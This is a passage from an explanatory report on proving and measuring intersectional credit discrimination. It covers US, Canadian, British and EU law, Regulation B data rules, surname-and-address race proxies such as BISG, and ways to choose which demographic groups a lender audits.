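| Race plus sex | White women | 70% | 22 points | 0.69 |
| One trait made a difference | The same applicant as a man, or as white | Not in the table; 72% and 70% are rough guides | – | – |
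| Neither trait | White men | 64% | 16 points | 0.75 |

The comparison with white men gives the smallest gap here because this lender approves them less often than it approves white women or Black men. At a lender that favored white men, the same comparison would usually give the largest gap. All the ratios here fall below 0.8, so the choice of comparison group wouldn't change the first impression, but it could if the disparity were smaller.

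The third theory arguably fits current law best. The Supreme Court adopted its method in *Bostock*, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) it again stressed that Title VII protects individuals, whichever group they belong to. The theory also avoids the Hydra problem of multiplying protected subgroups. If a lender refuses a Black Catholic woman but would have approved a Black Catholic man, it has discriminated by sex, and no court has to decide whether Black Catholic women are a protected class.

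The but-for test works less well when either of two traits would have been enough for a refusal. If a lender refuses all women and all Black applicants, a Black woman would still have been refused had she been a white woman or a Black man, so on a literal reading of the test neither trait made a difference. Congress dealt with this problem in employment law in 1991 by making it enough that a protected trait was a "motivating factor". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such provision, and since 2009 the Supreme Court has been unwilling to read one into laws that lack it. In practice, a lender this crude would lose on the figures for sex alone or race alone.

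A more common difficulty is that the test was designed for decisions in which someone considered the trait. If the invented lender's model doesn't use race or sex as an input, changing only those entries in an applicant's file leaves her score the same. She would have to show that the lender chose some other input as a proxy, with the intent that Regulation B now requires, or bring a disparate-impact claim. A court hearing such a claim has to compare groups, so it must decide which groups count.

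### Combinations under the credit Act

Section 701(a) joins its characteristics with "or", as Title VII does, so the argument from *Jefferies* also applies to it. That argument isn't strong by itself, because the trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* was applying a statute with the same "or" and concluded that plaintiffs could sue over race or sex "but not a combination of both". The rejected "solely" amendment is part of Title VII's history and isn't direct evidence about credit law.

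The influence of employment law on the Act is better evidence. Congress had Title VII cases in mind when it expanded the list of protected characteristics in March 1976, and courts have since looked to Title VII case law too. But Congress can't have been endorsing either side of the argument about combinations, because the trial judge did not decide *DeGraffenreid* until that May and *Jefferies* came four years later.

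In one respect, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act accommodates combined claims better than employment law does, because it lists race, sex, marital status and age in the same clause. The trial courts that refused sex-plus-age claims in employment did so because Congress had dealt with age in a separate statute. That objection doesn't apply to credit, so an older woman can bring her whole complaint under one Act. The Act does let lenders use age in certain scoring systems, but this doesn't allow them to score older women more harshly than older men because of their sex.

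Public-assistance income and the use of consumer credit rights have their own clauses, and an advocate of separate claims might argue that Congress kept them apart on purpose. The separation matters less under the second and third theories. If a lender rejects women on public assistance but accepts men on public assistance with similar finances, sex made the difference, and the women need not prove anything under the other clause. If the lender accepts women who earn the same income from wages, the rejected women could rely on the public-assistance clause instead.

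The Act was also aimed at a combination from the start: the married women whom lenders refused credit in their own names.

*Miller v. Perdue*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon in 2018, is one of the few credit decisions to involve several grounds. Taunya Miller wanted to buy an heirloom tomato farm in Texas and applied to the Department of Agriculture for two loans of $35,000 and a larger loan to buy the land. The department denied the two smaller loans, citing her credit history and problems with her business plan. She sued, alleging sex and age discrimination.

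The department had obtained a joint credit report on Miller and her husband. Its rules called for a joint report for the larger loan but only her individual report for the small ones. The judge held that using the husband's credit history against Miller would be evidence of discrimination by both marital status and sex, and left that claim for trial. The judge dismissed the age claim because Miller had no evidence that anyone had considered her age.

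The judge let sex and marital status support each other but considered age separately. She did not ask whether the department would have treated a man of Miller's age differently, or discuss *Lam*, although Oregon is in the Ninth Circuit. Miller doesn't seem to have argued that she faced discrimination specifically as an older woman, so the judge did not rule against such claims. The judge also borrowed the "motivating factor" test from Title VII, which would help an applicant who alleges discrimination on several grounds if other courts accepted it.

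No reported decision appears to settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a combination of characteristics as such. Housing law, which also covers mortgage lenders, does not settle it either. Kelley found no judicial opinion accepting combined claims under the Fair Housing Act as of 2019, and attributes this at least partly to the difficulty of proving them. The Supreme Court has not squarely ruled on the question even in employment law.

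A court that reached the question in a credit case would probably allow a claim based on a combination of protected characteristics. The statute's wording permits such a claim, and *Bostock* supports it. The opposing authority is *DeGraffenreid*, a 1976 trial court decision that the appeals court declined to endorse in full, so a lender would be unwise to rely on it.

### How combined claims fare in court

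Plaintiffs who are allowed to bring a claim on combined grounds may still be less likely to win. Best, Edelman and colleagues studied a representative sample of federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Mayeri (2015), in *Intersectionality and Title VII*, quotes their main finding, published in 2011: plaintiffs who alleged discrimination on more than one ground were "only half as likely to win" as other plaintiffs. The difference remained after they controlled for many other features of the cases. They also found that plaintiffs who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group had lower odds of success, whatever they alleged.

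The study can't show that judges are hostile to combinations. A plaintiff with weak evidence may list every available ground, hoping that one succeeds, which would lower the success rate for combined claims even if judges were perfectly fair. The sample contains only judicial opinions, so it leaves out settled cases, which may include many of the strongest. "More than one ground" covers people who complained of race discrimination and sex discrimination as separate events, as well as those who argued that the two worked together. The sample also ends two decades before *Bostock*.

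Another study Mayeri cites, by Minna Kotkin (2009), has the same ambiguity. In a sample of rulings made without a trial, employers won 96% of cases with multiple claims, compared with 73% of employment discrimination cases in general. *Lam's Legacy* cites the 96% figure as the share of cases lost by workers who allege intersectional discrimination, but a worker can bring multiple claims without alleging intersectional discrimination.

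Still, both studies point in the same direction, and there is a plausible reason. A plaintiff usually needs to find someone outside her class whom the defendant treated better in similar circumstances. A narrower class also has fewer members whose treatment could reveal a pattern. In Rosabelle Judge's case, the court found her statistics on Black women too sparse to be useful. A lender with thousands of applications produces more evidence than an army promotion panel, provided someone knows which groups the applicants belong to.

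Newer cases can also fail. In *Cheung v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, an Asian American plaintiff sued in Maryland for discrimination based on race, sex, national origin and disability. The National Women's Law Center's *Cheung v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* page reports that a state appeals court upheld the dismissal of the race, sex and national-origin claims in March 2026, despite the center's brief urging it to recognize intersectional discrimination. The ruling sets no precedent.

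### Laws that name combinations

Some legislatures have addressed combinations by statute rather than leaving the matter to judges. Section 3.1 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, added in 1998, covers practices based on several prohibited grounds or on "the effect of a combination of prohibited grounds". The Act applies to banks, and the word "effect" means that a customer does not have to prove intent. Of the laws discussed here, this one fits the invented lender most closely. A Canadian bank with that lender's approval rates would have to justify the outcome for Black women, no matter how well it treated women and Black customers overall.

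California's SB 1137, in force since January 2025, added "any combination" of protected characteristics to the state's main civil rights laws on employment, education and business services. The business services law, the Unruh Civil Rights Act, covers lenders but generally requires proof of intentional discrimination. The amendment therefore helps Californians less in challenging a neutral credit model than in challenging a loan officer's decision.

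Britain enacted a narrower rule in section 14 of the Equality Act 2010, which would let a person claim direct discrimination because of a combination of two characteristics without proving discrimination on either one separately. The comparison is with someone who has neither characteristic, so a Black woman would compare herself with a white man. Parliament limited the section to two characteristics, much as the court had limited claims in *Judge v. Marsh*, and excluded claims about neutral rules with unequal effects. The government announced in 2011 that it would not bring the section into force. Labour promised stronger protection against dual discrimination in its 2024 manifesto, but section 14 still appears not to be in force.

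In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the European Union's top court held that combining two grounds could not produce a new category of discrimination when there was no discrimination on either ground alone. David Parris, a retired lecturer, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme required members to have married or entered a civil partnership before they turned 60. Parris was born in 1946, and Ireland did not recognize civil partnerships until 2011, so he could not have met the condition. Younger gay men could still meet it, and straight men of his age had been free to marry. The court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, so his claim based on the combination failed too. Under that reasoning, the lender that approves only Black men and white women would not be liable for discrimination.

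The EU has since changed its law on pay to cover intersectional discrimination. Its Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 7, 2026, defines discrimination to include discrimination based on sex combined with other protected grounds such as race, religion, disability or age. The directive doesn't cover lending, and it doesn't require employers to collect data on any of those grounds except sex. A Black woman in Europe may therefore have the right to compare her pay with that of Black men and white women but lack the figures to do so.

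## Finding out which applicants belong to which group

The invented lender's table shows approvals by race and sex. A mortgage lender could make this kind of table from its own files, but car lenders and credit card issuers usually could not, because Regulation B forbids them to ask applicants for their race or sex. These lenders have to estimate both from names and addresses, and a mistake about either race or sex puts an applicant in the wrong cell.

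### What lenders may ask

Under Regulation B, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars a creditor from asking about the race, color, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant, or of anyone else in connection with the loan. A loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's religion can't hold it against her, but without that information the lender can't check whether its rules work against people of that religion.

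The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1999) proposed letting lenders record such characteristics, as long as they generally didn't consider them when deciding on credit. The final rule, in 2003, kept the ban and added an exception for self-tests. The regulation now has several exceptions:

- Lenders must ask for race, ethnicity and sex when someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance a main home. Lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) also report the answers to the government.
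- From 2028, the largest small-business lenders must ask for the same details about a business's principal owners.
- Any lender may ask about all five characteristics for a self-test, a check on its own compliance that has some legal protection.
- A lender may ask for the information it needs to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program.
- A court, an enforcement agency or a state or local law may require a lender to collect the data.

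A lender that asks applicants which groups they belong to as part of a self-test must tell them that they don't have to answer, that it is asking in order to monitor its compliance, and that it may not discriminate because of their answer or a refusal to answer. People who decline to answer may differ from those who do, so approval rates calculated from the answers could be misleading.

Outside these last three exceptions, the rules for the main characteristics are as follows:

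| Characteristic | Credit card or car loan | Loan to buy a main home |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | May not ask | Must ask |
| Sex | May not ask, but the form may offer an optional title such as Ms. or Mr. | Must ask |
| Religion | May not ask | May not ask |
| Age | May ask | Must ask |
| Marital status | May ask for a car loan; generally not for a card in one person's name | Must ask |

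A mortgage lender can therefore use applicants' self-reported race and sex to compare Black women with Black men or white women, and can break the groups down further by age. A card issuer knows applicants' ages but must guess both their race and sex.

Hardly any lender has data on religion. If Muslim women suspect that a bank treats them worse than Muslim men or other women, usually neither they nor the bank can check this from its loan files. Religion is also hard to infer, because the US census doesn't ask about it, so there are no official tables linking it to surnames and neighborhoods as there are for race.

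### Small-business loans from 2028

Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to collect data on small-business loans. The CFPB issued a rule in 2023 and narrowed it in 2026, before lenders had to comply. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), a lender must start collecting data on January 1, 2028, if it makes at least 1,000 covered small-business loans in each of 2026 and 2027. The old threshold was 100. A business now counts as small if its revenue is $1 million a year or less, down from $5 million. According to *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule*, the narrowed rule covers about 280 lenders, down from about 2,500.

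The ethnicity, race and sex of the principal owners are still on the list, so analysts will be able to identify loans to businesses owned by Black women. But Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* notes that the CFPB dropped the detailed racial and ethnic categories, so the data will show Asian women as a group but not, for example, Vietnamese women. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Revised Section 1071 Rule* reports that the form now offers only male and female for sex and no longer asks whether a business is LGBTQI+-owned.

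The CFPB also removed the fields for prices and reasons for denial. A regulator may see that a lender turns down Black women unusually often, but it will need the lender's own files to find out why, or whether the Black women the lender approved paid more.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

For most other credit, the usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the agency calculated it:

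1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the share of each name's holders in six racial and ethnic groups. For example, 73% of people called Smith are white and about 22% are Black.
2. Find the applicant's census block group, a small neighborhood, and work out what share of the country's adults in each racial group live there. If the address is imprecise, use the ZIP code.
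3. For each group, multiply the figure from the surname by the figure from the address. Divide each result by the total for all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

As a formula, where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose an applicant called Smith lives in a block group that is 60% Black and 40% white. In 2010, 12% of American adults were Black and 67% were white. Black adults are therefore 5 times as common there as in the country as a whole, and white adults about 0.6 times as common. These ratios can replace P(place | race) because they differ from it only by a factor that cancels out in the division.

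- Black: 0.22 × 5 = 1.100
- White: 0.73 × 0.6 = 0.438
- Probability that she is Black: 1.100 ÷ 1.538, or about 72%

The result is higher than the neighborhood's 60% because people named Smith are more likely to be Black than adults in general (22% compared with 12%). If she lived in a block group that was 5% Black and 95% white, the same calculation would give 8%.

The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications from people who had stated their race. The correlation between applicants' estimated probability of being Black and whether they said they were Black was 0.70 (a perfect proxy would score 1), compared with 0.58 using only addresses and 0.40 using only surnames. But the correlation was only 0.06 for Native Americans and 0.05 for multiracial people, so the method can't reliably identify Native American women, for instance. The CFPB also had to leave out 12% of its original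 sample, almost always because the applicant's surname wasn't on the census list.

### Adding sex to the estimate

For sex, the CFPB used first names and public data from the Social Security Administration. If 75% of people with an applicant's first name are women, she has a 75% probability of being a woman. Multiplying this by the race probabilities for the Smith in the example gives:

| | Woman (75%) | Man (25%) |
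|---|---|---|
| **Black (72%)** | 54% | 18% |
| **White (28%)** | 21% | 7% |

The multiplication assumes that race and sex are independent once the lender knows the applicant's names and address. That can easily be wrong, since some first names are mostly female in one racial group and evenly split in another. Suppose 90% of white people with this first name are women, but only 50% of Black people with it are. If the probability that the applicant is Black is still 72%, the probability that the applicant is a Black woman would be 0.72 × 0.5, or 36%, instead of 54%. To calculate this properly, the lender would need the sex ratio of each first name within each race.

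BISG already relies on a similar assumption, that within each race a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that relatives often share a surname and live near each other. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a fix proposed by Greengard and Gelman, who used state voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

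### How errors change the measured gap

Xin and colleagues tested a version of the method that also uses first names to estimate race. They applied it to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered, and assigned each voter to the most probable group. Of the voters labeled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. About a third of all the Black voters were labeled white.

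The measured rate for a labeled group is the average of the true rates of everyone given that label, including anyone labeled wrongly. Suppose the invented lender has to use proxies, and that 70% of the applicants it labels Black are Black and 90% of those it labels women are women. Suppose also that the errors are random and leave the size of each group unchanged. Then only 63% of the people labeled Black women are Black women (0.7 × 0.9). Another 27% are white women, 7% Black men and 3% white men.

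The approval rate for this mixed group is 56.1%, although the true rate for Black women is 48%. The rate for people labeled Black men is 68.1%, although the true rate is 72%. The measured gap is therefore 12 points, half the true gap. The four-fifths ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, so the lender passes the test only because of its labeling errors. The gap between Black and white applicants also shrinks, from 7 points to 4.4, but by a smaller proportion, because mistakes about sex don't affect it.

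Errors that aren't random can make a gap look bigger. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance prices for people of their age and sex in their ZIP code. Based on voters' stated race, Black voters faced monthly prices $2.66 higher than white voters did. Putting some voters in the wrong group would by itself have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with estimated race the gap was $3.42. The estimate was still too high after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, and neighborhood levels of income, poverty and unemployment.

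This is probably because the proxy tends to assign people the most common race in their ZIP code. Black voters in mostly white areas get labeled white, so the group labeled Black contains too many people from areas where insurance costs more. This may be an extreme case, because prices in the study depended only on ZIP code, age and sex. A credit model also uses each applicant's own income and payment history, so errors linked to location should matter less. Even so, *STRATA* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Greenwald and colleagues in which proxy errors biased measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

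### Labels or probabilities

A lender with estimated probabilities of group membership can either assign each applicant to one group or count each applicant partly toward several. The first method, called hard assignment, usually uses a threshold, such as treating anyone with a probability of at least 80% as a member and everyone else as a non-member.

Thresholds leave many people out. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, 11,073 applicants had said they were Hispanic. Counting only applicants whose estimated probability of being Hispanic met an 80% threshold gave 8,314, or 25% fewer. Adding up every applicant's probability gave 11,516, or 4% more.

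The loss is worse for combinations of characteristics. An applicant with an 85% probability of being Black and a 90% probability of being a woman passes the 80% threshold on each characteristic. But the applicant's probability of being a Black woman, assuming independence, is 76.5%, so a lender that applies the threshold to combinations would leave this applicant out.

Thresholds can also exaggerate gaps, a problem that came up after federal regulators relied on BISG in a $98 million case against the car lender Ally in 2013. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) set out to explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. In one of their examples, a rich neighborhood has 70 applicants of race A and 30 of race B, and a poor neighborhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40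 points. If an analyst labels everyone with the majority race of their neighborhood, the estimated rates become 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

Chen and colleagues propose using probabilities as weights instead. The applicant called Smith would add 0.54 to the number of Black women and, if the lender approved her, 0.54 to their approvals. A group's estimated approval rate is the sum of its weighted approvals divided by the sum of its weights. In the example with two neighborhoods, this gives the correct rates of 70% and 30%.

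The weights work there because the lender treats neighbors of different races alike. If it approves white applicants more often than their Black neighbors, the weights assign some of the white applicants' approvals to Black applicants and understate the gap. This weakness matters because investigators are trying to find lenders that treat similar neighbors differently.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. Thresholds overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and higher thresholds generally overstated them more. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of unlabeled applicants from 6.5% to 63%. Weights understated the gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white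 applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbors. The public data had no surnames, so the errors might be smaller with BISG.

Weights are probably the better choice for combinations because they keep every applicant in the calculation and their bias is easier to predict. If weighting produces a large gap between Black women and other applicants in a market where lenders tend to favor white applicants over their neighbors, the true gap is probably even larger.

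### How much a proxy can prove

Any single estimate of the gap between groups depends on assumptions that a lender can't check without knowing people's race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, therefore calculate the whole range of gaps consistent with the data.

Suppose 100 applicants each have a 72% probability of being Black, so about 72 of them are, and the lender approves 60 of the 100. If it approved all 28 of the others, it approved only 32 Black applicants, a rate of 44%. If it approved none of the others, it approved 60 of the 72 Black applicants, or 83%. The actual approval rate for Black applicants could be anywhere between these two figures.

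The range is wider for a combination of race and sex. If the same 100 people each have a 54% probability of being a Black woman, the approval rate for Black women could be anything from 26% to 100%. A larger sample of similar people wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is separate from sampling error. The lender would need better proxies or further assumptions.

Kallus and colleagues tried their method on 14,903 mortgage applications from white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They used county, income or both to estimate race. Every range they calculated for the gap between one race and the rest contained the true value, but the ranges were wide and all included zero.

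That result partly reflects weak proxies, since county and income predict race much less accurately than surname and block group do. A second study, of dosing for the blood thinner warfarin, used genetic data that were much more closely related to both race and the right dose. With these data, the researchers could tell that the dosing formula was less likely to identify patients who needed a high dose if they were Asian. A lender with good proxies might likewise establish that a gap exists, but for a combination of protected characteristics, the range of possible gaps will often be too wide to show how large the gap is.

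### Privacy and the case for asking

The simplest solution would be to ask applicants directly, but many people don't want to tell a lender their race or religion because the lender could use the answer against them. Kallus and colleagues note that health insurers have trouble collecting data on race partly because people fear discrimination.

One reply is that the ban gives only limited protection. A car lender already has the applicant's name and address, so it can estimate her race without her consent, and she has no chance to correct a mistake. Mortgage lenders have also collected these data for decades. Still, an estimate based on a name is less certain than the applicant's own answer, and the ban probably keeps lenders from learning applicants' religion, which they couldn't easily work out otherwise.

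A better reply is that the people who decide on loans don't need to see the answers. Xin and colleagues point to British government work on trusted third parties, which could hold demographic data and test a company's decisions without showing the company anyone's answers. Chen and colleagues mention research on similar checks using encrypted data, though they say lenders lack secure systems for this. In the United States, using a third party would still need to fall under one of Regulation B's exceptions, most likely the one for self-tests.

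To check combinations, the third party would have to keep each person's answers together, because it could not calculate the approval rate for Black women from separate totals by race and by sex.

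## Turning characteristics into a workable list of groups

Once a lender knows or has estimated its applicants' characteristics, it has to decide which groups to compare. With two races and two sexes, the invented lender can check all four combinations by eye. A real lender has to consider more characteristics, with more values for each, and there are soon too many combinations to investigate.

### Counting the groups

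To find the number of cells, multiply together the number of categories for each characteristic. If there are n characteristics, with k₁, k₂ and so on up to kₙ categories:

Number of cells = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

A cell specifies every characteristic, but many of the groups that matter specify only some. "Black women", for instance, includes Black women of every age. To count these groups too, give each characteristic one extra option, "any". Then subtract the one combination that is "any" throughout, since it contains everybody:

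Number of groups = (k₁ + 1) × (k₂ + 1) × … × (kₙ + 1) − 1

For the invented lender, this gives 2 × 2 = 4 cells and 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 groups: the four cells, plus men, women, Black applicants and white applicants.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers many characteristics besides race and sex. The table below adds some of them one at a time and shows how many of the lender's 10,000 applicants would fall in an average cell.

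| Characteristics | Cells | All groups | Applicants per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity (6 categories) and sex (2) | 12 | 20 | 833 |
| + marital status (3) | 36 | 83 | 278 |
| + age (2) | 72 | 251 | 139 |
| + public-assistance income (2) | 144 | 755 | 69 |
| + religion (8) | 1,152 | 6,803 | 9 |

Lenders rarely have data on religion, so most could not go beyond the fourth row. Even there, the average of 69 is misleading because real applicants cluster in a few large cells, and many of the other cells contain few people or none.

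Europe has the same problem. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 combinations there, excluding age. This count combines three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

A computer can calculate 755 approval rates instantly, but someone then has the harder job of working out which of the low rates are meaningful and investigating them.

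### Choosing the categories

The counts depend on how finely the lender divides each characteristic. Marital status has three categories in the table because Regulation B lets a lender that asks about it use only the terms "married", "unmarried" and "separated". "Unmarried" covers people who are single, divorced or widowed, so a lender might not see in its figures that it was rejecting divorced women but approving women who had never married.

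Race is harder to divide into groups. The six categories come from the census surname list, which combines Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested how much this kind of grouping matters. They trained models on California census data to predict outcomes such as a person's income or whether their commute was longer than 20 minutes. The training data classified Asian and Pacific Islander people in one of three ways: as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. Whichever grouping a model was trained with, they measured how strongly it predicted the favorable outcome for people who actually had it, and compared the results across the ten-plus groups.

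The finest labels did not always produce the smallest gaps. For commuting times, the best result came from a method by Kearns and colleagues trained with only two groups. This may be because a model given very small groups learns their quirks instead of any real pattern. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the training labels by testing them, guided by knowledge of the groups' history, but checking the finished model at the finest level the data allow. Lenders can't use race as an input to a credit model, so the advice about checking is more useful to them. They should keep detailed categories on file even if their summary reports combine them.

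### Where to cut age

Age has no natural categories, so the lender has to choose cutoffs. An obvious one is 62, because Regulation B defines applicants aged 62 or over as elderly and forbids scoring systems from counting their age against them. The public mortgage data use seven age bands as well as a marker for 62 and over. Using seven bands instead of two would raise the number of cells from 144 to 504 and the number of groups from 755 to 2,015.

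A single age cutoff can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 66% of women under 62, 130 of 200 women aged 62 to 69 (65%), and 35 of 100 women aged 70 or over (35%). The approval rate for all women aged 62 or over is 55%, which is 0.83 times the rate for younger women, so the lender passes the four-fifths test. For women aged 70 or over, the ratio is 0.53, below the test's threshold of 0.8.

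Narrow age bands create tiny groups. Himmelreich and colleagues generally divided people by decade of age in a set of well-known research datasets, and merged any decade with fewer than five people. One credit dataset came with its own age groups and included only two divorced or separated men aged 25 or under.

The lender should choose its cutoffs before it sees the approval rates. Otherwise someone can keep moving the line between "younger" and "older" until the gap in approval rates disappears.

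### People who don't fit the categories

A lender could put an applicant who is both Black and Asian in a multiracial category, so that each person belongs to exactly one group. But that category also includes people who are white and Native American, and there is little reason to expect a lender to treat them all alike. It also removes some women who consider themselves Black from the figures for Black women. The lender could instead count the applicant under both races. The groups then overlap and their totals add up to more than the number of applicants, which is harmless as long as nobody treats the repeated entries as separate people.

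Wang and colleagues tried three ways of handling people who had chosen "Other" as their race: keeping them as a separate group, moving each one to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, or leaving them out of training. Keeping them separate often gave the most accurate predictions of whether they had a job. For income, no approach was consistently best. The category can also be more specific than its name suggests. In the 2000 census, 97% of the people who chose "Other" as their race also said they were Hispanic.

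The lender also has to decide how to group applicants who leave the question blank. When someone applies for a mortgage in person and declines to answer, the lender has to record race, ethnicity and sex from the applicant's appearance or surname, so some entries are guesses. In online applications, the fields may stay empty. A lender that drops these applicants from the analysis won't notice if it approves unusually few of them. Adding an "unknown" category to each of the five characteristics increases the number of cells from 144 to 756. A sensible compromise is to report one approval rate for everyone with missing data and check whether it differs much from the rate for other applicants.

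Nonbinary applicants often cannot be identified in the data. The mortgage form lets people tick both "male" and "female", but the new small-business form requires a choice, and a method that estimates sex from first names can only return a probability of being a woman or a man. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) gives the example of airport body scanners, whose operators must press a button for male or female. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, has described setting off an alarm whichever button the operator presses. Comparing false alarms for men and women would not reveal this problem, because the system has no category for the people it affects.

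A lender with a few nonbinary applicants on file may want to move them into a larger group. Wang and colleagues warn against assigning people to a gender they have said is not theirs. The lender could report the number of nonbinary applicants and their outcomes separately, if doing so wouldn't identify anyone.

### Two applicants on one loan

Many mortgages and car loans have two applicants, who may belong to different groups. If a Black woman and a white man apply together and the lender refuses them, an analyst could count the refusal under Black women, white men, both or neither.

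The easiest method is to use the characteristics of whoever is named first. This can create a gap out of nothing. Suppose a lender receives:

- 100 applications from Black men on their own, and approves 45;
- 100 from Black women on their own, and approves 45;
- 100 from Black married couples, and approves 70.

The lender treats single applicants of both sexes identically. But if the husband's name comes first on every joint form, the lender's figures will show 115 approvals for 200 Black men (57.5%) and 45 for 100 Black women (45%). The ratio is 0.78, below the warning line, only because couples have two incomes and the lender has counted them all as "men".

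The public mortgage data avoid this by recording the sex of such a couple as "joint". But the figures for women then leave out most married women, and "Black women" covers only those who apply alone or with another Black woman. A lender could instead give every pairing its own category, which would turn four cells into 10 categories and 144 cells into 10,440.

The best method is probably to count a joint application once for each applicant and compare joint applications only with other joint applications. In the example, Black men and Black women would each have a rate of 45% when applying alone and 70% when applying as part of a couple. Counting each applicant also fits the law, since a refusal affects both people. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a lender discriminates against an applicant if it treats them worse because of the people they associate with, so the white husband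 would have a claim if the lender refused the couple because his wife is Black.

### Ways to shorten the list

Merging categories is the simplest way to shorten the list, and it makes the remaining groups larger. But it can hide the disparities that intersectional groups are meant to reveal. If the hypothetical lender merges Black women with Black men, the combined group has a 60% approval rate, and the 48% rate for Black women is no longer visible. Merging Black women with white women hides it even more. The safest merger is between groups that the lender has reason to think it treats alike, but it can't be sure of that without first looking at them separately.

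A lender can also limit how many characteristics a group combines. The 755 groups in the example consist of 15 single-characteristic groups, 84 pairs, 224 groups of three characteristics, 288 of four and 144 of all five. A lender that stopped at pairs would have 99 groups to check, following the rule in *Judge v. Marsh*, where the court let plaintiffs combine no more than two characteristics. It would check Black women and older women but miss a problem confined to older Black women.

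The lender could also choose groups with a known history of mistreatment. Crenshaw focused on race and sex because courts had failed Black women in particular, and a lender could similarly start with groups that appear in past cases, complaints and research. This produces a short list with a reason for every entry. However, a group appears in the historical record only if someone has studied it or brought a case. If nobody has had the data to compare Muslim women with Muslim men, a lender can infer very little about how they are treated from the lack of evidence.

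Finally, the lender can have an algorithm search for badly treated groups, but someone still has to define the family of groups it searches. The most familiar family is conjunctions, which are groups defined by joining characteristics with "and", such as applicants who are Black and female and over 62. The formula above counts these groups.

A larger family of groups uses linear thresholds. Each characteristic gets a weight, and the group consists of everyone whose weights add up to at least some cutoff. For example, an applicant might get one point each for being Black, being a woman, being 62 or over, and receiving public assistance. With a cutoff of three, the group includes older Black women, older white women on public assistance, and older Black men on public assistance. If a lender treats people badly whenever they have any three of these characteristics, the search can find that pattern,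 which no single conjunction describes.

Four yes-or-no characteristics produce 80 conjunctions and 1,880 threshold groups, not counting "everyone" and "no one". Even thresholds can't define every possible group. For example, no set of weights can pick out Black men and white women together while leaving out Black women and white men, although thresholds can pick out either group alone.

A search may find a worst-treated group that is hard to describe to a manager or a judge, especially if the weights are numbers like 0.37. Gohar and Cheng explain that finding the worst-treated group in a rich family of groups is as hard as a well-known learning problem, so practical methods take shortcuts and may miss that group. Some methods also discount small groups. Kearns and colleagues, for instance, multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that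 if the largest permitted product is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population can never fail the test, even if the lender refuses all its members and approves everyone else.

Some definitions of fairness don't need a list of groups. Gohar and Cheng describe a 2018 proposal by Yona and Rothblum that requires a model to give similar results to similar people in all but a small fraction of pairs. This protects every group above a certain size without naming any of them. But someone has to define "similar". If the definition includes years with the same employer, Black women whom local employers refused to hire will not count as similar to the men those employers did hire, and the rule will allow the model to give them worse results.

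### What employment regulators have required

For official guidance on which combinations to check, lenders have to look to employment law, where regulators have taken opposite approaches.

In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the federal agencies that issued the 1978 selection guidelines answered questions about them. One was whether employers should compare men with women and Black with white applicants, or compare all four combinations of race and sex. The agencies answered that there was "no obligation to make comparisons for subgroups". They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two.

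The invented lender is a counterexample because it passes the four-fifths test on race and on sex while approving Black women at 0.67 times the rate for Black men. One invented example can't show how common such cases are, and the agencies gave no evidence that they are rare. The agencies still required employers to keep records, and they accepted that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could suggest discrimination.

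The answers also required employers to check a group only if it made up at least 2% of the local labor force, their applicants or their own workforce, depending on the decision.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, which the Justice Department considers unconstitutional. But the department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims.

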